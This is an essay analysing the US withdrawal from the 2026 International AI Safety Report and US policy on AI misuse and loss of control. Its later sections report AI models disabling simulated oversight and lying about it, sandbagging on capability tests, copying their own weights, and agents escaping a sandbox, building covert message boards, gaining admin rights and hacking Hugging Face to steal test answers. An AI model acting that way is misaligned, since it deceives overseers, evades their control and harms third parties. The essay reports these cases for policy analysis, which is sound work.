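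In one documented case, a US government programme shaped the report's findings, rather than the reverse. The AI Cyber Challenge supplied some of the strongest evidence on hacking in the 2025 report.

The Biden administration supported the report but did not depend on it. It had its own institute, its own testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and access to secret intelligence. When Trump took office, his officials could therefore stop backing the report without rewriting any known American policy.

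## How and why did the United States stop backing the report?

The Trump administration initially stayed involved with the report. It put forward its own nominee, who was on the panel by July 2025, and the United States was apparently still a member in late November. But it was missing from the list of countries when the 2026 report came out on 3 February. The US government has given no known public explanation, so any account of its reasons has to start from the order of events.

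### Abby Warren joins the panel

The UK government updated its list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The American on it was Abby Warren, deputy general counsel for AI and technology at the US Commerce Department. According to her official department biography, *Abby Warren*, she oversees legal and policy questions about AI, in support of the department's mission "to foster innovation and economic growth".

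Warren came to the department from the Senate Commerce Committee, where she was chief counsel for oversight and investigations. Before that, she handled commercial lawsuits at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. She had also worked for the Senate on the Supreme Court nominations of Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett. Khan was a lawyer too, but he had two physics degrees and had spent years studying chips. Warren's biography lists no technical training, though she could ask the department's specialists at NIST for help with a draft.

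The fact that Warren was nominated matters more than her qualifications. The Trump administration had inherited Khan's listing, but somebody in it must have chosen Warren, or at least passed her name to London. The administration could easily have left the seat empty, as the same list has Australia and the Philippines as "Awaiting nomination". The date of her nomination is not public, but she probably took the seat after the membership review that was due when the Paris summit ended in February 2025. By then, Vice President JD Vance had already criticized the focus on AI safety at that summit.

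### Thirty countries become 29

Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), which announced the first full edition, put the number of nominating countries at 30, alongside the UN, the EU and the OECD. The First Key Update and the Second Key Update, which the UK government published in October and on 25 November 2025, gave the same number. Both updates refer readers to the membership of the panel for the 2026 report, so the figure was at least meant to describe the new panel.

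The 2026 report lists 29 countries, and its abstract gives the same number. The United States is the only country on the July list that is missing. China and all the other G7 members are still listed. The two empty seats do not explain the lower number, because Australia filled its seat with Liming Zhu of CSIRO, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the Philippines is also listed. The match between the list and the abstract's count rules out an unlisted American, although the report introduces the list with the words "including from", which might suggest that it is incomplete.

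A casual reader could easily miss the change. The organisers' press release, carried by AAP, refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". That is accurate, since there are 29 countries and three organisations, but the wording does not show that one country has dropped out. Bengio describes several changes to the new edition in his foreword, such as its narrower scope, but does not mention this one. Neither do the British and Indian ministers who wrote the other two forewords.

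If the Second Key Update was correct, the United States left the list in the ten weeks between 25 November and 3 February. These dates are uncertain because both Key Updates describe the panel in the same words, which the organisers may have copied from the first to the second without checking. The British government's own list doesn't help date the departure, since its page shows no update after 4 July 2025.

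### What Bengio told TIME

Almost everything known about the decision itself comes from an article by Harry Booth, published in TIME on 3 February 2026. Booth reported that the United States, unlike the year before, had "declined to throw its weight behind" the report. He wrote that Bengio had confirmed this and said that the US had provided feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

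Bengio was in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to invent a refusal that made his report look less widely supported. But this is only his account, paraphrased by a journalist, and two parts of it are unclear.

Booth almost certainly uses "earlier versions" to mean drafts of the 2026 report rather than previous editions, since he contrasts them with "the final version". If so, Warren or a colleague did the private part of a panel member's job, reading at least one draft and sending comments, before the United States refused to back the report publicly.

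"Sign" is harder to interpret, because the published procedures have no signature step. It probably means agreeing to appear in the list of countries. The secretariat may have asked each government to confirm its entry before publication, and the Americans may have said no. Or the Americans may have asked, unprompted, to have their country's name removed. There is also a small chance that the organisers added a formal approval step and never published it.

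Booth also called the American decision "largely symbolic" and wrote that the report did not depend on US support. That is his own judgement, and the only remark he quotes from Bengio on the subject, "the greater the consensus around the world, the better", is milder and suggests that wider support does help. The newsletter equitablefutures made much more of the news, concluding in *Disappointed But Not Surprised* that the US would not join "the international scientific consensus" on the risks of AI. Bengio had not gone that far, and a government's decision not to back a report does not necessarily mean that it rejects the findings.

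Booth wrote that it was unclear whether the US had "balked at the report's content" or was simply retreating from international agreements. No later explanation from the US or British government has settled the question. Governments sometimes explain such decisions. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, and a British minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), later explained Britain's decision in a letter to a member of the House of Lords who had asked. She wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. A similar letter from the Commerce Department would answer most of the questions below.

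### The order of events

Any explanation has to account for why the same administration joined the panel in 2025 and left it within about seven months.

| Date | The report | What the US government did elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A review of the panel's membership falls due | Vance speaks against "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris |
| June 2025 | | The Commerce Department takes "Safety" out of US AISI's name |
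| July 2025 | Warren is on the panel list | |
| August 2025 | | The US lets the UN create a scientific panel on AI by consensus |
| September 2025 | | The US attacks "so-called 'existential risks'" at the UN Security Council |
| October and November 2025 | The Key Updates still count 30 countries | |
| December 2025 | | The US launches Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains |
| January 2026 | | The US leaves the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization |
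| 3 February 2026 | The 2026 report lists 29 countries | |
| 12 February 2026 | | The US votes against appointing the UN panel's members |

China's membership can be ruled out as a reason because it had not changed. A Chinese nominee had sat on the panel alongside Khan since 2024.

### Did the Americans object to the findings?

The simplest explanation is that the US government read the drafts and disliked them. This fits well with Bengio's account that it commented on the text and then refused to be associated with it, which suggests it did not get the changes it wanted.

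The withdrawal of US support also fits what the administration was saying at the time. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* reports that Bengio, speaking by video link at a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, warned of loss of control, of malicious use in bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, and of excessive concentrations of power. The American speaker later listed three "ideological fixations" that he considered dangers to progress: social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* identifies him as Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and links the administration's opposition to global rules to its scepticism about risks on that scale.

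An official who agreed with Kratsios and Vance would have had many objections to the 2026 report. It has a section on loss of control, which in its extreme form is the main existential risk people associate with AI. It has another on the labour market, where the administration also had firm views. Vance had told the Paris summit that AI would "never replace human beings".

The 2026 report dropped four subjects that the 2025 edition had covered: bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bias and the environment are close to two of the three fixations on Kratsios's list, so on those subjects the 2026 report should have been easier for the Trump administration to accept than the edition it had inherited.

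No document shows that any government requested the narrower scope, though the United States may have done so. IISD, a think tank that works on sustainable development, says that the panel's tasks include shaping the scope, and Bengio wrote that he had narrowed it after "extensive consultation". The planning phase ran from February to July 2025, so Warren could have taken part towards the end. But the reasons Bengio gave were unrelated to the United States. He thought that careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was high, and he wanted the report to complement other work, including that of the new UN panel.

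Dropping the four subjects also meant that a larger share of the report dealt with risks at the frontier of AI, including loss of control, which was unlikely to please the administration. The change is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the United States left over climate or equity, but hardly any evidence against the idea that it left over existential risk.

A nominee who objected to one section did not have to leave. The UK government says on its page about the procedures that "dissenting views can be noted in the report", and Ireland's nominee had used that right in 2024. The United States could have stayed and asked for a footnote that called the evidence on loss of control speculative, but there is no sign that it tried. It may have considered a footnote too weak, since its name would still have been on the list at the front. Or the right may have lapsed, because the 2024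 procedures covered only the first two reports.

No one has identified a sentence that the Americans wanted changed. Bengio told TIME that they gave feedback, which could mean a demand to delete the section on loss of control or a list of corrections to the section on current capabilities.

### A retreat from international bodies?

Booth also suggested that the report had been caught up in a wider withdrawal from international agreements and organisations. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. On 7 January, Trump also signed a memorandum to take the country out of 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, the climate body that had helped to inspire the AI report.

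The timing suggests that these withdrawals may have influenced the decision about the report. If the Key Updates are reliable, both happened within the same ten weeks. An official deciding in January whether to list the United States at the front of an international scientific assessment would have known that the president had just withdrawn the country from the best-known assessment of that kind. Refusing would have been the safe choice, whatever the official thought of the report's contents.

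The connection between the report and the other US withdrawals is looser than it seems. Trump ordered the exits from the climate agreement and the World Health Organization on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and they took a year to take effect. In mid-2025, his Commerce Department nominated Warren, so evidently nobody there thought that leaving the World Health Organization meant leaving the AI report too. The January memorandum was a new decision, but its list includes neither the report, which is not an organisation and has no treaty to leave, nor the OECD, which has a representative on the report's panel.

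The United States also continued to take part in other international work on technology. Its *Explanation of vote* in the UN committee on disarmament that autumn said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about the security of information technology, though it warned against "new exorbitant costs". The United States sent a large delegation to the Delhi summit in February 2026, where the British government had planned to showcase the report. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists among the delegates William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Department of Commerce, which had supplied the report's American nominee.

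*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July. A senior adviser from Kratsios's office gave a speech there about adoption and economic growth, although the United States had condemned the forum five months earlier.

The closest parallel to the report is the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 expert members and publishes an annual summary of existing research. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus on the text. The United States did not block the panel, although on the same day it demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth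 of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1.

By February the United States had changed its position. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States insisted on a vote on the 40 appointments to the AI panel on 12 February 2026, nine days after the AI safety report came out. The appointments passed 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The US representative registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies her as Lauren Lovelace and quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". America's allies in Europe and Asia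 voted in favour.

In August 2025, the administration had a nominee on one international scientific review of AI and did not oppose the creation of another. By mid-February 2026, it had left the first and voted against the second. The two decisions could be a coincidence, but it is more likely that opinion in Washington hardened against such reviews during the autumn and winter. This change in policy on AI reviews was much narrower than a general withdrawal from international affairs.

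The parallel is limited because the American complaint in New York was about the powers of the United Nations. The AI safety report is not a UN report, although the UN has a seat on its panel. Britain commissioned it and a Canadian professor runs it, so Lovelace's argument about mandates would not apply.

### The word "safety"

Another possibility is that the Americans objected to the report's title and everything it stood for, and that the text hardly mattered.

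Vance set the tone in a speech in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying that his subject was AI opportunity and not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He noted that an earlier conference had taken safety as its title, meaning the Bletchley summit, which had commissioned the report. He also said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", a line Axios (2025) quoted again that September. In June, the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from US AISI's name.

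Kratsios returned to the theme in Delhi, a little over two weeks after the 2026 report appeared. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" would protect established companies from competition and leave developing countries behind. He was pleased that the summits had moved from talking about safety to action and then impact, but suspected that the changes were mostly "cosmetic". He also urged countries not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". That could easily describe how he saw the report, but he did not mention it, and the only forum he singled out was the UN's Global Dialogue.

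An objection of this kind would explain why the United States was willing to comment on drafts but not to be named in the report. Comments are private, and might improve a document that other governments were going to read anyway. But being listed would have publicly tied the US government to a report with "safety" in its title, shortly before Kratsios argued in Delhi that safety was the wrong subject.

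The problem with this explanation is that the title was already known in July 2025. Warren was listed as a member of the panel even though Vance had already given his speech and the department had already renamed its institute. Vance's speech was also less hostile to cooperation than the famous line suggests. He said that America "wants to partner with all of you", and most of his complaints were about regulation, which the report is not allowed to recommend.

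Other governments also moved away from the word "safety". Lawfare describes how the G7 scaled back its concern with AI safety and returned to messages about prosperity. Britain removed "Safety" from the name of its institute but continued to run the report's secretariat from it. The other six G7 countries all stayed on the panel. A change of vocabulary is therefore not enough to make a government leave, though few of the others had leaders who attacked the old vocabulary in speeches.

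Different people may have decided on the nomination and the refusal. A deputy general counsel can join an advisory panel and send in comments without consulting the White House. But she would need her superiors' approval to agree to a public listing before a major summit, and they may have been hearing about the report for the first time. This is a guess, but large governments often work this way, and it would explain why the administration seems to have changed its mind so late.

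### Caution about seeming to endorse a text

The last possible explanation, and the least political, is that the Americans had no strong feelings about the report but did not want anyone to think they had approved it.

Bengio's use of the word "sign" supports this reading, and so does the choice of nominee. Warren's job was to advise the department on its legal position, so she would have been quick to ask what a listing implied. The answer gave some cause for concern, because the UK government wrote in its notice about the panel that it expects members to promote the findings in their own countries.

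For example, Germany's nominee, Antonio Krüger, described the report as a reason to set up a German AI safety institute. He did so in *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, from DFKI, the German AI research centre he heads. The report makes no policy recommendations, but a panel member can use its findings to support one. An American official who did the same would have been calling for an AI safety institute just after her own department had renamed its own.

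The organisers, however, had been making it easier for cautious governments to stay. From October 2025, their publications stated that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and did not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. The "technical feedback only" wording, which a government lawyer might ask for, was new in the first publication after Warren joined.

It is not known whether she did, and the request could have come from another government's lawyers. But the new wording weakens the case that the US left out of caution, whoever requested it. If the Americans asked for it, they got it, and something else must have made them leave. If they did not, they still had better protection in February 2026 than in January 2025, when the US was listed without that sentence. The organisers slightly weakened the disclaimer in November by adding "necessarily", but it is hard to believe that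 a country would leave a panel over that one word.

The administration was also willing to sign international documents on AI that it liked. Tanner and colleagues describe the declaration that launched Pax Silica in December 2025, in the middle of the ten weeks in question. The declaration is non-binding and concerns the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. In June 2026, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement that took a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The administration signed documents that promoted opportunity but declined to endorse the one about safety, which suggests that its caution about endorsement depended on the content.

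### Which explanation fits best?

The evidence suggests that the US government made a political decision, late in the process, not to appear on an international report about AI safety. That would explain Warren's nomination, the comments on drafts, the final refusal to be listed and the UN vote nine days later. Caution about appearing to endorse the report probably contributed, because it would explain why dislike of the report led to a refusal to be listed. The withdrawals of January 2026 would have made refusing easier.

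The most serious alternative explanation is that the United States objected to the report's findings on loss of control. This fits Kratsios's remarks at the Security Council, and it fits better than any other explanation with the fact that the Americans had read the drafts. It may also be compatible with the main explanation, since someone who regards existential risk as an ideological fixation will dislike both the report's title and much of its contents. The lack of any known American request for a change or a dissenting note counts against it. A general retreat from international bodies is the weakest explanation on its own, because the United States kept attending other meetings about AI.

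All of this is at best a reasonable inference, based on speeches that do not mention the report and on the assumption that officials in different parts of the government thought similarly.

### The evidence that would decide it

The American comments on the draft would be the most useful document for explaining why the United States stopped backing the report. If the United States asked for the section on loss of control to be cut or rewritten, and the writers refused, the leading explanation would be that it objected to the findings. If the comments contained only a few technical corrections, they would almost rule out that explanation. A request to change the title, or to describe the panel's role more modestly, would suggest that the United States objected to the name or was cautious about endorsement.

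The next most useful evidence would be the correspondence between the secretariat and the Commerce Department from November 2025 to February 2026. It should show what the Americans declined to sign, and whether the refusal came from Warren's office or the White House. If it mentions the president's review of international organisations, a general retreat would become a plausible explanation again. Both governments have freedom of information laws that might cover these papers, but officials could use exemptions in either law to withhold them.

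A quicker check would be to ask one of the other nominees. About thirty people know whether the organisers asked their governments to sign anything before the 2026 report came out. If no government had to sign, Bengio or Booth was using "sign" loosely to mean being listed. If they all did, the organisers had added a step that is not in the report's published procedures, and the United States may have refused something more formal than being listed.

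## Did the Trump administration reject the findings or only the report?

American officials spoke dismissively of AI safety in 2025 and early 2026, but during that time they acted as if some of the 2026 report's findings were true, because they kept testing AI models for some of the dangers it describes. They treated misuse and loss of control so differently that whether they rejected the findings needs a separate answer for each.

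### Cyberattacks in the 2026 report

Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-sponsored groups were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Underground markets sold ready-made AI tools and AI-written ransomware, which reduced the skill an attacker needed. A year earlier, the 2025 report had described attackers as only "beginning to use" such systems.

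In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. Nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out entirely alone. The International AI Safety Report attributed this to models being unable to reliably complete long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

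The test results were uneven. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, the US government contest that had supplied evidence for the 2025 report, one system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, and some that were already there. Another system came in the top 3 per cent in a hacking contest for high school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

The International AI Safety Report could not determine whether AI had made cyberattacks more frequent or more damaging overall. Recorded attacks had increased, but part of the increase might have come from better detection. Like both earlier editions, the report left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

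Much of this was out of date within six months. In spring 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Earlier models had failed at such long sequences. In July, AI agents attacked a real company without human direction.

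### Biological and chemical weapons in the 2026 report

Bengio and colleagues reported that AI now matched or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. Such troubleshooting usually depends on practical laboratory experience, and the lack of it had been one of the main obstacles for novices.

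The evidence on whether AI models help people more than an internet search does had also changed. Earlier studies had found little or no additional help. In a more recent one, models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that resemble the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers use these substitute tasks because a realistic study could break national security laws or weapons treaties. The International AI Safety Report said larger studies were needed to confirm the result.

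OpenAI and Anthropic had already released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year after an early warning in its own tests.

Specialised biological tools, which design proteins or predict how a pathogen will behave, had far less protection. Only 3 per cent of the 375 tools in one survey had any safeguards. Researchers had also used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects only bacteria.

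The International AI Safety Report still does not estimate the overall risk. Building a weapon requires equipment, regulated materials and skill with difficult procedures, and experts disagree about how much these barriers still hold back a novice with a good AI system.

This assessment has held up better than the one on hacking. According to *AISN #78*, a summer 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the non-profit SecureBio reviewed the chemical and biological capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It rated the risk of catastrophe from known types of weapon as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons as low but substantially uncertain.

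### American policy on misuse

The Commerce Department renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as a break with regulation and censorship. But the department told CAISI to keep testing models for "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The 2026 report covers the same subjects in its sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical risks.

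The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 took the same position. Most of it concerns faster innovation, more data centres and exports of American technology. It also warns that the most powerful models may soon create new national security risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and it assigns CAISI to evaluate models for these risks. The plan calls for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers, which would make biological weapons harder to build. Bengio and colleagues later listed the same measure as a way to reduce the risk.

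CAISI's best-known early evaluation, in September 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This was a test for misuse, but it also suited an administration that wanted customers to buy American AI.

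In May 2026, the department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let CAISI test their models before release. It had also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made under Biden, to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier enthusiasm for innovation "without guardrails". CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, said that rigorous measurement was essential to understanding frontier AI and what it meant for national security, reasoning that could largely apply to Bengio's report too.

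Within weeks, the department deleted its announcement of the agreements, in which it had promised checks for cyberattack vulnerabilities, the risk of military misuse and flaws in national security. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* noted that the old link now led to CAISI's website and that the testing had not necessarily stopped. The government did not explain the deletion. Fall had the job only because his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly been forced out after four days. Officials evidently disagreed about how closely the government should work with AI companies.

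In June, the administration went further with an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice.

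Export controls restrict who may obtain a technology, so their use against Anthropic is better explained by fear of foreign governments or criminals obtaining a powerful model than by fear of the model itself. The administration also had a separate quarrel with Anthropic, which had lost a Pentagon contract over its safety restrictions. Even so, officials who considered AI misuse merely speculative would have had little reason to take a leading American company's best products off the market for almost three weeks.

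The framework was complete by early August. Officials described it to the main AI companies at a closed meeting on 4 August but did not publish it, according to the Center for AI Safety. It reportedly covers the cybersecurity capabilities of new models, which is narrower than CAISI's brief, which includes biology and chemistry. Soon afterward, the White House was planning to add open-weight models once they reached the frontier. Democratic senators asked for a detailed public framework, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the existing one.

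The administration did not reject the findings on misuse. It tested for the dangers the report describes, and in June 2026 it acted on them more forcefully than the Biden administration had with its voluntary guidance. It differed from Bengio's team mainly over publication. The 2026 report is public, while the American framework is known only from what officials told companies and journalists.

### Loss of control in the 2026 report

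Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of late 2025 could not cause loss of control. For that to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. People would also have to deploy it where it had the opportunity, for example by letting it run code, make payments or access an energy grid.

The new evidence was mostly about abilities and came mostly from laboratories. Some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous capabilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During an evaluation, OpenAI's o3 produced reasoning about whether the task was a test. In at least one study, researchers presented files to a model as its own code and weights, and the model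 copied them to a new server.

These results mean that safety testing is less reliable. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a developer may release it without discovering what it can do. The International AI Safety Report lists this among the main changes since its 2025 edition.

They also gave reasons for calm. Agents still failed at long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, though the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, so they could not easily spread copies of themselves. When models did try to evade oversight, they typically failed in basic ways or researchers caught them. Experts' views still ranged from finding loss of control implausible to thinking it could end in human extinction.

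### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. The Center for AI Safety identifies them as the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet connection. On one test, the models broke out of the sandbox and hacked Hugging Face to steal the solutions instead of solving the problem themselves. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were outside the sandbox for several days before OpenAI realised.

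OpenAI's researchers gave a longer account at a security conference on 5 August, which the Center for AI Safety summarises. The events seem to have begun in May, when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and the model tried to ask other models for it. Agents in separate test environments were soon leaving each other messages and helping each other with their tests. Some gained administrator rights to company systems, and on 4 July a change they had made caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the rights, fixed the flaw, removed the agents' message board and continued training. Within days the agents had built another message board, and this time they got out. Their recorded reasoning suggests that some recognised they were exceeding the scope of the test.

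The breach does not meet the 2026 report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI regained control, and the damage seems to have been limited. The agents were seeking test answers rather than power. Because OpenAI had removed the safeguards, the episode is weaker evidence about the products customers use.

But events in July went beyond the report's evidence. In February, the International AI Safety Report could cite attempts to evade oversight mainly from staged experiments, in which researchers usually caught the models. In July, the agents evaded a real company's oversight, did so again after the company intervened, and broke into another company. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations as early as April. Meta found similar cases.

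### The federal response

Members of Congress from both parties reacted quickly. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The Frontier Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Other members wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic with questions about the breaches, and Senator Bernie Sanders called on the companies to pause AI development.

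Both bills deal with loss of control more directly than any guidance US AISI wrote under Biden. A kill switch is for a system that has stopped doing what its owner wants. But a member or two of Congress can introduce a bill, so these bills show concern among legislators rather than federal policy.

How the executive branch responded is less clear. The testing framework appeared less than three weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, but it came from an executive order signed in June, before the breach was public. As reported, the framework would also do little to prevent a similar breach, because the review takes place in the 30 days before a model's release. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, when one of the two models had no release date. The Frontier Act would cover internal use, and unpublished parts of the framework might too.

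The 2025 Action Plan had called for research on this problem. It noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produces a particular output, and it proposed a programme, led by the military research agency DARPA with CAISI's help, on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust. Its concern was that the armed forces cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The 2026 report raises a similar concern about misalignment, but the plan treats the problem as an engineering one that limits the usefulness of AI, and does not mention the possibility that people might permanently lose control.

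CAISI also asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. Agents can do damage without a malicious user, so the subject is close to loss of control, even if the word "securely" suggests cybersecurity.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Two months after the breach, American officials had to discuss loss of control in front of other governments. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he also promised to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice. The choice of department is revealing because prosecutors can charge a person who misuses a model but can do nothing to a model that escapes on its own.

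The next day, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats, and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a common way to report them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for common standards for testing for both misuse and loss of control.

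Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new structures of global governance, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also said dialogue could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

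A year earlier, in the same chamber, Kratsios had dismissed "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation. In 2026 he reportedly argued only that the worries did not justify a pause or a new international body, not that they were unfounded. This small change brought his position closer to the evidence, though it may partly reflect his audience, since two of America's most important AI executives had just told the Council that they shared the worries.

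The administration was more flexible with China. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised a concern about misuse, saying that talks between the two countries would focus on best practices to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. According to The Wire China, American media had also reported, without official confirmation, that the leaders' agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, along with autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools.

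Xi Jinping came to Washington on 24 September and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

At the summit, the two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, which both confirmed (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of what Trump now wanted everyone to call "super intelligence", with the next meeting due by November. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

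If an escape like the one at OpenAI counts as an incident, the United States has accepted an international arrangement for an early form of loss of control. If the channel covers only attacks that one country might blame on the other, it is a conventional crisis line with a new subject. Either way, the White House announced the channel two days after Kratsios warned the Security Council about global governance, and incident reporting was one of the things Bengio had asked the Council for.

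### Accepting the risks, or only some of them?

This conduct could mean that the administration accepts the risks in the report but wants to assess them itself, or that it accepts only the risks that fit its idea of national security. CAISI would test for hacking and weapons in either case, so American policy on misuse cannot show which explanation is right. Policy on loss of control can, because that risk can arise without an enemy and so may not fit the administration's idea of national security.

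| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's instructions, June 2025 | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not among the examples |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Cyberattacks and weapons | Research on control, for reliability |
| Testing agreements, May 2026 | Cyberattacks and military misuse | Not singled out |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | National security concerns | No known role |
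| Testing framework, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | Unknown, as the text is secret |
| Agreement with China, September 2026 | Probably covered | Possibly covered |

The public descriptions of CAISI's work concentrate on hacking, weapons and military uses. If the administration simply preferred to do its own assessments, CAISI's published tasks would probably also include tests of whether models evade oversight or behave differently when they detect an evaluation. The administration also agreed to discuss the risks of AI with China, its main rival, which fits badly with a purely national approach. It seems to object much more to international bodies that might restrict American companies than to international talks.

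The national security reading fits better, though it has weak points. It would be strange for officials to propose the Action Plan's research programme for a risk they did not believe in at all. Much of the government's testing is also secret, and CAISI could be examining loss of control without saying so. It is too early for a firm verdict because the framework's contents are not known.

The definition of national security can also expand to include new risks. When the Commerce Department told CAISI in June 2025 to look at "demonstrable" risks, it could leave out loss of control because the evidence came from laboratories. That omission has been harder to defend since July 2026. The escape of OpenAI's agents demonstrated the risk through a cyberattack, which American agencies already know how to investigate. If loss of control enters federal policy, it will probably be as a branch of cybersecurity,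 and officials may never use the report's term for it.

The administration therefore rejected the report but not its findings on misuse. In 2025 it openly scorned concerns about loss of control, but by September 2026 it held only that the problem, real or not, did not justify slowing down or handing authority to anyone else. Because the report makes no policy recommendations, a government could hold that position and still accept everything in the section on loss of control, though there is no public evidence that the administration does.

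### The position in December 2026

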